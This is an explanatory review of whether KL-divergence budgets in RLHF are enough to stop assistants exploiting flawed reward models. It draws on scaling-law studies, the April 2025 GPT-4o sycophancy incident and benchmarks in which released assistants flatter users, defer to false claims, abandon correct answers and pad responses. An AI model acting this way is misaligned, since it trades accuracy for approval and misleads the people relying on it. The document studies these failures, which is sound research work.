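# Sycophancy and Length Bias in Deployed Assistants as Evidence on Whether KL Budgets Are Enough

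## How a KL penalty limits training against a learned reward

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are large language models that developers train, late in their development, to give answers that people prefer. People cannot grade every answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would choose, and then train the assistant to earn high scores from it. The reward model makes errors, and an assistant trained against it for long enough drifts towards the kinds of answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore usually limit how far the assistant may move from the model it started as. They measure this distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and limit it by penalizing it or by ending training early.

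The sufficiency claim holds that a KL limit makes a judge's exploitable flaws a secondary concern, because an assistant that cannot move far from its starting point cannot exploit them much. Yet released assistants still flatter people and write more than a question needs. Suppose a user pastes in a job application that names the wrong employer and asks whether it is ready to send. The assistant replies with four warm paragraphs on tone and structure and mentions the wrong name only in the last line. If its developers trained it under a KL limit, the limit may have failed. On the bounded-exploitation reading, the limit may have held, and the flattery is a small, acceptable side effect of training that works. The flattery may also have come from a stage of training that the limit does not govern, in which case it is not evidence about the limit either way. Choosing between these explanations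 requires knowing what a KL limit restricts and what it leaves alone.

### The stages of training

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Olmo 3, an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which follows 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example answers, about 2.2 million of them for the Olmo 3 chat model. The preference stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a human or machine annotator preferred. The chat model had roughly 260,000 such pairs.

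The developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes training in this order, followed by a round of reinforcement learning in which the model tries out answers and training reinforces those that score well. The scores in that last round come from checks of correctness. The developers applied no KL penalty to it, and a KL limit in the preference stage restricts only that stage. In 2025, after a GPT-4o update had flattered users, OpenAI described similar training for ChatGPT: supervised fine-tuning of a pretrained base model on ideal answers from people or existing models, then reinforcement learning on reward signals from a variety of sources.

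Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how developers usually obtain the judge. The SFT model writes two answers to each prompt, annotators pick one, and the developers train a model that outputs a single number, r, so that its scores predict the picks. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

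When two responses have equal scores, each is predicted to be preferred half the time. A response that leads by one point is predicted to be preferred 73 percent of the time, and one that leads by two points, 88 percent. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of zero has no special meaning. The scores also don't measure quality directly, because training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the annotators' picks, and those picks are noisy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two early projects in which annotators agreed only 68 and 72 percent of the time.

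### The penalty and its solution

The KL divergence compares two models' probabilities over whole answers. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the one from which preference training starts, which is normally the SFT model. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. In words: take the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, and average over the answers that the trained model now gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An unchanged model has a divergence of zero. A model that stops giving nine tenths of its former output, and keeps the remaining tenth in its old proportions, has moved by log 10, about 2.3 nats.

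Training with a KL penalty then maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the average score minus β times the divergence, averaged over prompts. The coefficient β is a price: it fixes how much extra score a departure from the reference model must bring to be worth making.

Developers use a KL penalty for two reasons. Korbak and colleagues show that without one, the optimal model gives the single highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward model is perfect. The penalty preserves variety in the model's answers, and it was used for this before chat assistants existed, under names such as "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control". Rafailov and colleagues give the second reason, which is that the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the assistant near them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment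 Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways in which training against a reward model can go wrong. The assistant may produce answers so unfamiliar to the reward model that their scores are meaningless, or the reward model may have learned a spurious correlation and reward a feature that merely accompanies good answers. The penalty targets the first problem, but a spurious correlation can affect the scores of ordinary answers close to the reference model's.

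The objective has an exact solution:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescales the results to sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the scores as the evidence. Real training only approximates this policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the common algorithms optimise substitutes for the KL-penalised objective.

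An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. The reference model responds to the job application in one of three ways. It gives a short answer that points out the wrong employer (probability 60 percent), a vague one that says it depends on the job (30 percent), or a long one that praises the letter and mentions the wrong name at the very end (10 percent). The judge scores these answers 1, 0 and 2, which is the proxy reward. The gold reward, meaning the quality the developers actually want, is 1, 0 and 0.5, since a buried warning is better than none.

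| β | Short, corrects | Vague | Long, flatters | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 62% | 24% | 13% | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 61% | 11% | 28% | 0.18 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 3% | 54% | 0.69 | 1.51 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 10% | under 1% | 90% | 1.79 | 1.90 | 0.55 |

At β = 1 the long answer's factor is e², about 7.4, and the short answer's is e, about 2.7, so the odds in favor of the short answer fall from 6 to 1 to a little over 2 to 1. As β shrinks, the proxy reward keeps rising. The gold reward also rises at first, because training removes the vague answers, but it falls once praise displaces the correction. This second phase, when the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls, is called overoptimization. A judge's exploitability is how much proxy reward a model can gain from the judge's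 errors without getting any better. Here the error is that the judge gives 2 points to an answer worth 0.5.

The gold reward is highest near β = 1, where the flattering answer's share has almost tripled. In this example, a developer who tuned β perfectly would still release an assistant that flatters more than the SFT model, and would be right to prefer it. So a limit that prevents overoptimization does not necessarily prevent an increase in flattery.

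The meaning of β varies between papers. Here β multiplies the KL term, so a larger β is a tighter limit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) divides the KL term by β, so a larger β is a looser limit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) does the same in one place and elsewhere uses β for the noise in annotators' choices. In other work β is a coefficient in a fitted curve. Even when two papers both multiply the KL term by β, their values aren't directly comparable, because doubling every reward score has the same effect as halving β.

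### Other ways to spend a KL budget

A KL penalty is one way to limit divergence. Aouad and colleagues instead write the limit as a ceiling, maximising the proxy reward subject to KL ≤ K. They describe setting this ceiling in advance as a "consensus recipe" for preventing overoptimization. K is the KL budget, the amount of divergence that training allows, and for a fixed judge every β corresponds to some K. In the table, K is 0.18 nats when β = 1. People also use "budget" for the divergence a run ended up with, whether or not anyone set a limit beforehand.

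Early stopping limits KL divergence by limiting the number of training steps. Developers run reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty or none, and stop while the proxy reward is still rising because the gold reward may already be falling. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. In their runs the gold reward depended only on the divergence reached, so a penalty had about the same effect as stopping earlier, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also keeps each update close to a recent version of the model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats stopping at a KL threshold as an implicit KL penalty.

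Best-of-N involves no training. The developer draws N answers from the reference model, has the judge score them and keeps the top one. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores and increases the divergence from the reference model. The usual formula for that divergence is log N − (N−1)/N, which gives about 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound. The bound is close when the model rarely repeats an answer and too high when there are few possible answers. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 returns the flattering answer 34 percent of the time, and the true divergence is 0.45 nats.

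KL budgets do not compare well across optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N, both to raise the gold reward and to reach the point where further optimization lowered it. The KL in nats measures how far a model has moved from its starting policy, but it tracks how strongly the model has been optimized against the learned reward only within a single method.

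Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate judge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues turned the solution above around, so that the score becomes β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Put into the Bradley-Terry model, that term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on pairs of a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋:

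−log σ( β · log[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β · log[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)] ),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The assistant itself now plays the part of the judge. To express a 73 percent preference, it must shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of e^(1/β). With β = 0.5 that factor is 7.4. With β = 5, the value that the researchers behind *WildTrace* (2026) used for one pass of DPO over the SFT version of Olmo 3, it is 1.22.

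In DPO, β controls the KL budget less tightly, because the loss is computed only on a fixed set of pairs and does not measure the divergence on answers the model currently generates. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models at seven values of β to represent seven KL budgets. Final divergence depended on β, but at the same β it was much higher for small models than for large ones. They also tested IPO, a loss whose inventors had argued that DPO does not enforce the KL constraint effectively. IPO generally ended at a lower divergence than DPO for the same β. Quality fell past a certain budget for every loss they tried, so removing the separate reward model does not remove overoptimization.

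### What stands in for gold reward

Nobody can observe gold reward directly, and human ratings are too expensive to collect at every step of every run, so experimenters use a substitute. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They treated the large model's score as the gold reward and the smaller models' scores as proxy rewards.

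This design isolates the errors a judge makes in imitating its annotators. It cannot detect the annotators' own errors. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since people may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. If annotators like flattery, a gold model that imitates them well will score it highly too, and the flattery will appear as improvement on a curve of gold reward.

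### Sycophancy and length bias

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or yielding to the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Suppose a user writes, "I get 112 for 17 times 6, can you confirm?", and the assistant answers, "Yes, 112 is right", although it answers 102 when asked only for the product. This is deference, which means following a claim in the prompt. It would be capitulation if the assistant had first said 102 and then dropped that answer when the user objected. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy as the rate at which a model endorses the user's stance on prompts where the stance is false. They exclude mistakes the model would make with no stance in the prompt, because those are failures of competence.

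Length bias is a judge's tendency to score longer answers higher than their content deserves. For example, if a user asks in which year the Berlin Wall fell, a judge with length bias would score "In 1989" below a reply that gives the same year after a paragraph on the Cold War and ends with an offer of further help. Gao and colleagues suggest that this bias might arise when longer answers are better throughout the judge's training data, because the judge may then learn to reward length even where it adds nothing. They report that optimized models in their setting produced very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, name redundancy and excessive caution as other patterns that judges overrate in the same way.

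Length bias is a property of the judge, and the matching behaviour in the assistant is verbosity. "Sycophancy" is used for both the judge's bias and the assistant's behaviour, but a judge can overrate agreement without the assistant agreeing too much, and vice versa. Training multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, so even a judge that strongly favours flattery has little effect if the reference model almost never flatters. Consistent with this, Shapira and colleagues find that the effect nearly vanishes where the reference model is already confident of its answer whatever the user believes. Conversely, if the SFT model flatters in 30 percent of its answers, the assistant can remain sycophantic even when the judge does not favour flattery. The KL penalty is zero at the reference model, and a larger β keeps the assistant closer to that 30 percent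 rate.

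## The case that a KL budget is enough

The claim that a KL budget is enough has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, developers can choose the reward model that best predicts annotators' picks, ignore how exploitable it is, and rely on a KL limit to contain exploitation. In the weak form, an assistant trained under a KL limit still earns some reward from the reward model's errors, but the amount is small and developers can predict it. If the strong form is right, testing a reward model for length bias or a tendency to overrate flattery is wasted effort. If only the weak form is right, such tests are useful but prevent only modest harm.

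Çağatan and Akgün (2025) come close to the strong form in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They write that the KL term in the standard training pipeline "prevents overoptimization and distributional shift", though they say this in passing and do not argue for it. The weak form has more support, which comes from work on scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from quantities such as a model's size, the amount of data or, here, the KL budget. Gao and colleagues began this work on reward models. They do not hold the strong form themselves, since they list making reward models more robust to optimization as an open problem.

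### The gold peak

Gao and colleagues trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate their gold model, then optimized an assistant of 1.2 billion parameters against each one. Two formulas closely fit the gold reward's rise to a peak and its fall once overoptimization sets in. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

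reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

R is the average gold reward, measured relative to the starting model. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to each setting, and b is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b measures how fast the judge's errors reduce that gain.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying out several, so a good fit alone would prove little. For best-of-N, they settled on the formula using values of N up to 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats. They then ran N up to 60,000, about 10 nats, and the new results followed the predicted curve.

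The formulas also show how much it costs to miss the peak. The slope is zero at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Dividing each curve by its height at the peak removes both constants, which leaves a single shape for each method:

| KL spent, relative to KL at the peak | Gain kept, best-of-N | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 75% | 85% |
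| one half | 91% | 95% |
| equal | 100% | 100% |
| double | 83% | 92% |
| four times | 0% | 61% |

A developer who uses half the ideal budget therefore keeps more than nine tenths of the possible gain. The low end of the reinforcement-learning column is less certain, because Gao and colleagues note that their formula probably fails close to the starting model. Still, the table supports the weak form, because developers rarely know where the peak lies, and these curves imply that they can stay well short of it and lose little of the gain.

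The peak also moves predictably as the reward model grows. The constant b shrinks smoothly, and for reinforcement learning a single value of a fits reward models of every size. Training the reward model on more comparisons also raises the gold reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. An assistant with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than a smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the scaling laws may break down for models that can.

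One result bears directly on the strong form. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss (the error in predicting comparisons held out of training) would stand up equally well to optimization, whatever their size and amount of data. They found what they call weak evidence for this. If this holds, choosing the most accurate reward model also means choosing a less exploitable one. But every reward model in the experiment learned from the same gold model, so accuracy meant agreement with the gold reward itself, whereas a developer can measure only agreement with annotators.

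Gao and colleagues' experiment with a KL penalty, which acted much like early stopping, is less favorable to the case for a KL budget. At any given KL divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurable improvement in gold reward. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two, they set it to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning runs. In their setting, a KL limit determines how far training goes along the curve of gold reward against KL divergence, while the proxy reward model determines how high the curve rises and how soon it turns down.

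### A budget that grows with the data

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model of the problem. They imagine a large stock of possible answers whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (a different σ from the logistic function in the DPO loss). A prompt makes a fraction p of these answers relevant. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and the trained model may move at most K nats from a reference model that chooses without any knowledge of the rewards. The average gain in gold reward, Δ, then satisfies

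Δ ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

which for large M is about σ√(2·min{K, log(pM)}).

The K in this formula comes from a general inequality between distributions. For every positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the t that minimizes this bound gives σ√(2K). A model that moves K nats can therefore raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

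The data term comes from the limited number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the data give no information about the rest. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so even a perfect reading of the comparisons cannot gain more than that. The smaller term sets the cap.

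Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons and one answer in a thousand is relevant to a typical prompt. Then pM is 300, its logarithm is 5.7, and the gain is at most about 3.4σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful budget to 8.0 nats and the cap to 4.0σ. Aouad and colleagues advise that K should grow like log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. Developers cannot use this rule to set an actual budget, because p is a stylized stand-in for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, and nobody has measured it.

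The bound limits how much the assistant can improve, but not how much it exploits the judge. Beyond log(pM) the cap stays flat, whereas in experiments the gold reward often falls. Aouad and colleagues show that the cap is nearly attainable with an idealized judge that scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Training against this judge raises proxy and gold reward equally on average, so there is nothing to exploit. Ordinary reward models have no such guarantee.

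The inequality behind σ√(2K) does apply to exploitation, though, if it is used on the judge's error (proxy reward minus gold reward) instead of the gold reward. If the errors on the reference model's answers are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation s, training within K nats can raise the average error by at most s√(2K). This bound is the weak form of the sufficiency claim, written as a formula. In the job-application example at β = 1, where K is 0.18 nats, the judge's average overrating rises from 0.15 to 0.42 points. With s set to 0.64 to account for how lopsided the error is, the inequality would allow an average of up to 0.54.

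The same formula shows a weakness in relying on the limit. The cap grows with the square root of K, so halving it requires cutting the budget to a quarter, which also halves the cap on the gain in gold reward. The ratio of the two caps is s/σ at every budget, so tightening the limit reduces the possible harm and the possible benefit in the same proportion, and only a more accurate judge improves the ratio.

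Aouad and colleagues tested their law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from one chat model, paired them into as many as 300,000 comparisons, and measured the peak gold reward on 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, a curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, and a curve in M explained 57 percent. The first two are too close to tell apart. For the larger proxies, the √(log M) curve fit significantly better than the alternatives. It still fit well when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

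These results support the claim that returns on preference data diminish quickly, but they are weaker evidence about deployed assistants. Aouad and colleagues chose the best N for each proxy by looking at the gold reward, which developers cannot do. They used best-of-N and directly calculated the KL-penalized optimum on sampled answers, leaving reinforcement learning and human preferences to future work.

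### Training with and without the penalty

Other researchers have since compared runs with and without a KL term. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize online posts and had a larger language model compare its summaries with ones written by people. The SFT model won 25.6 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues used PPO against an ordinary reward model and against a "pessimistic" one, which they had adjusted to give lower scores to the answers that best-of-64 would pick while still predicting the recorded preferences.

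| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the ordinary reward model, training with the KL penalty clearly improved on the SFT model, and training without it gave a far worse result. The penalized model also did nearly as well as one trained against a corrected judge with no penalty, 40.2 against 40.8 percent. This is about the best support there is for the strong form of the claim that a KL budget is enough. But a model trained against the pessimistic judge moved more than ten times as far from the reference model and still produced good summaries, so a large divergence is not harmful in itself. Adding the penalty there lowered the result by almost five points.

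The KL penalty did less well on a second task, in which Xu and colleagues had models continue film reviews in a positive tone. The same classifier provided the preference labels and the final score. PPO with a KL penalty raised the score from 89.6 to 91.8, while PPO on the pessimistic reward model without a penalty reached 98.3. The penalty was safe here, but the model missed most of the available improvement.

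Çağatan and Akgün compared KL-penalized training with training that replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied answers without reference to the starting model. They used the same kind of summarization task, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, KL-penalized training stayed stable, but all three models overoptimized with the entropy bonus. With the bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its SFT version even at a twentieth of that rate.

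At a tenth of the learning rate, the smallest model improved on its SFT version, and it did about as well with the entropy coefficient set to zero, which removes the penalty entirely. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty and early stopping have similar effects, because a slow run of fixed length does not move the model far from its starting point. But Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, so the differences between model sizes could be due to chance. Together, the comparisons show that some limit on optimization is necessary when optimizing against an ordinary reward model. Neither paper measured how much length bias or flattery remained in the runs that the limit kept stable.

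### Accepting the bias that remains

The bounded-exploitation reading applies these results to deployed assistants. Its argument starts from a simple model that Gao and colleagues use to explain part of their data. Suppose that the judge's score is the gold reward plus independent random noise, and that both are normally distributed. An answer with a high score then owes some of it to quality and some to luck, in proportion to their variances. The part of each extra point that is real improvement is

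Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) ).

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold reward, 80 percent of each point gained in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. The other 20 percent is wasted but harmless, and the gold reward rises for as long as the proxy reward does. On this account, some of an assistant's flattery and padding is part of that waste.

The gold reward eventually fell in the experiments, so noise of this kind cannot be the only problem. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the judge learned from, and they give length bias as an example. This suggests that developers can use a KL limit to stop training before unfamiliar answers dominate, and accept the noise.

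Gathering new comparisons during training would not remove that cost. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the judge k times would increase the gold reward by b·d·log k, assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. This increase would offset part of the decline but would not reduce the loss that the noise causes.

A developer who accepts this reading would therefore set the budget near the KL at which gold reward peaks, and expect some bias there. At that point, a little more KL still raises the proxy reward, but the gains from real improvements and the losses from exploiting the proxy's errors cancel out in gold reward. A tighter limit would lose more in clarity, relevance and correctness than it gained by reducing flattery. The increase from 25.6 to 40.2 percent in the summarization experiment gives an idea of how much a developer would give up by refusing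 to train against an imperfect judge at all.

This argument concerns averages. Aouad and colleagues define K as the divergence averaged over prompts, so a model can stay within the budget while changing a great deal on a few kinds of question, such as requests for praise. Gao and colleagues add that very small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter a model's behavior within a small KL budget. A modest average loss is acceptable only if most of the loss falls on prompts where a wrong or flattering answer does little damage.

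### Whether KL measures the right thing

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak whatever its coefficient β, because it does not track how wrong the judge is likely to be. The judge is trained on answers that the reference model gives often, so its scores are least reliable for rare ones. KL grows only with the logarithm of an answer's increase in probability, so an answer made a hundred times more likely incurs a penalty of just 4.6β each time the model gives it. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence uses the ratio itself, which is 100, so Huang and colleagues propose a penalty that combines the two. If rewards range from 0 to R, an answer's probability can grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β) under a KL penalty, but only about 1 + R/β under the combined penalty. With R/β = 5, those factors are 148 and 6.

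Their example has four possible answers and ten comparisons. The reference model gives a safe answer worth 0.5 half the time and a worthless one 40 percent of the time. It gives each of two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, 5 percent of the time. About one time in eight, neither rare answer appears in any comparison, and the judge may then score the worthless rare answer 1 and the good one 0. At β = 0.2, the optimal KL-penalized model then gives the worthless rare answer 53 percent of the time, and its average gold reward falls from the reference model's 0.30 to 0.22. Under the combined penalty with the same β, that answer's share is roughly 15 percent and the gold reward rises to 0.36. A larger β would make the KL-penalized model give the worthless rare answer less often, but it would give the common worthless answer more often. Its gold reward never exceeds about 0.34 for any β.

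Huang and colleagues also prove that the χ² divergence limits how much less accurate the judge can become as the model moves away from the reference model. The judge's average error on the new answers is at most about √((1 + D)·ε²), where D is the χ² divergence and ε² is the average squared error on the reference model's answers. The KL-based cap s√(2K) depends on a stronger assumption, that the errors are light-tailed, meaning that errors many times the usual size are exponentially rare. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example where that assumption fails. A judge learns from 1,000 comparisons between answers 1 and 2 and only one between answers 1 and 3. Answer 1 is the best, but annotators are noisy, so answer 3 has a 27 percent chance of winning its one comparison. If it wins, the scores that best fit the data put answer 3 infinitely far ahead, and at any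 fixed β the optimal model gives answer 3 every time.

The objection is theoretically sound, but the practical gain from switching penalties is uncertain. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to choose the best β from the data, and their guarantee contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. When Xu and colleagues re-implemented their method, its summaries won 39.2 percent of comparisons, against 38.8 percent for DPO and 40.2 percent for PPO with a KL penalty. On the film reviews, it scored 92.8, against 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

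The χ² penalty is also aimed at answers that the reference model rarely gives. Flattery and padding are often common in the SFT model's answers, and annotators will have compared many examples of them. If the judge overrates these answers because annotators did, its scores match the annotators' preferences, and Huang and colleagues measure the error they bound against those same preferences.

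## The case that deployed assistants show it is not enough

The experiments behind the case for a KL budget used small models and substitutes for human judgment, but critics can point to deployed assistants. KL penalties and early stopping were familiar before ChatGPT, and the companies that build assistants have the staff and computing power to tune both. Their assistants still flatter users and pad their answers, and reward models tend to overrate these behaviours. On this argument, if a KL limit had made the reward model's flaws a secondary concern, those flaws would not be so visible in the assistants that companies release.

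Competing companies, with different models and data, have released assistants with the same faults, so one company's mistake cannot explain them. In the best documented case, an assistant became much more flattering after its developer changed the reward signals. If a KL limit had been containing errors in those signals, changing them should have had little effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

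That case is an update to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over two days, starting on April 24, 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By April 27, early usage had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation from OpenAI, attributes the problem to the company's focus on short-term feedback and reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

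The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not separate the effects of the individual changes.

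In that explanation, a reward signal had been keeping flattery down. Invented numbers can illustrate why a KL limit may not catch the loss of such a signal. Suppose the reference model flatters in half of its answers when users ask for feedback. The primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below a plain one, and the thumbs signal scores it one point above. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.8 points, and at β = 0.5 the optimal model flatters 17 percent of the time. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery lowers the reward by 0.2 points, and the rate rises to 40 percent. The divergence from the reference model falls from 0.24 to 0.02 nats. The more flattering assistant uses less of its KL budget because the old mix of rewards was suppressing a habit that the reference model already had.

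OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update either. Its offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare it with the current one, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

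This matters for early stopping as much as for the decision to launch, because early stopping needs a measure of quality that falls when the assistant gets worse. Users' approval did not fall here, so a developer who watched only offline scores and A/B results would have seen no reason to stop sooner.

### Sycophancy in other released assistants

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case that lasted a few days. Evidence of a more general problem goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the first survey of assistants in production. It tested Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. All five had been trained on human feedback.

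The survey used four tasks. In the first, the assistants commented on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, with or without a remark from the user such as "I really like the argument". The comments were more positive when the user said they liked or had written the text, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. In the second, the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions, and the assistants sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one even after stating high confidence in it.

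In the other two tasks, the user's first message contained an error. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by as much as 27 percent, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake in their analysis. Sharma and colleagues had checked beforehand that the assistants could name the right poet when asked, so ignorance does not explain these failures.

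Developers have since reported large improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for its reasoning version on a test built from conversations that resemble ordinary use. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users. OpenAI had added a sycophancy score to the reward signals. Anthropic reported in 2026 that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 had "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralizing, had risen slightly.

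Independent test results are less orderly. Across three generations of Google's Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports mean sycophancy scores of 1.43 for version 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The rise and fall are statistically reliable but modest, and the increase was concentrated in particular prompt categories and model variants. *PersistBench* (2026), which examines how assistants use long-term memories, reports high failure rates on its sycophancy test: 36 percent for GPT-5.2, 69.5 percent for GPT-4o, 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 99 percent for Grok 4. OpenAI had noted in its account of the GPT-4o update that user memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

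Assistants also give way in long arguments. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a confidently wrong user who raised a new objection on each of up to 25 turns. The conversations began with 100 questions containing a false assumption and 100 requests for advice based on a stereotype. A model "collapsed" if it asserted the false claim or the stereotype in its own voice, without conditions. Runs in which the first answer never stated the correct position also counted, and these are in the first column of figures.

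| Model | False assumptions: wrong from the start | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 62% |

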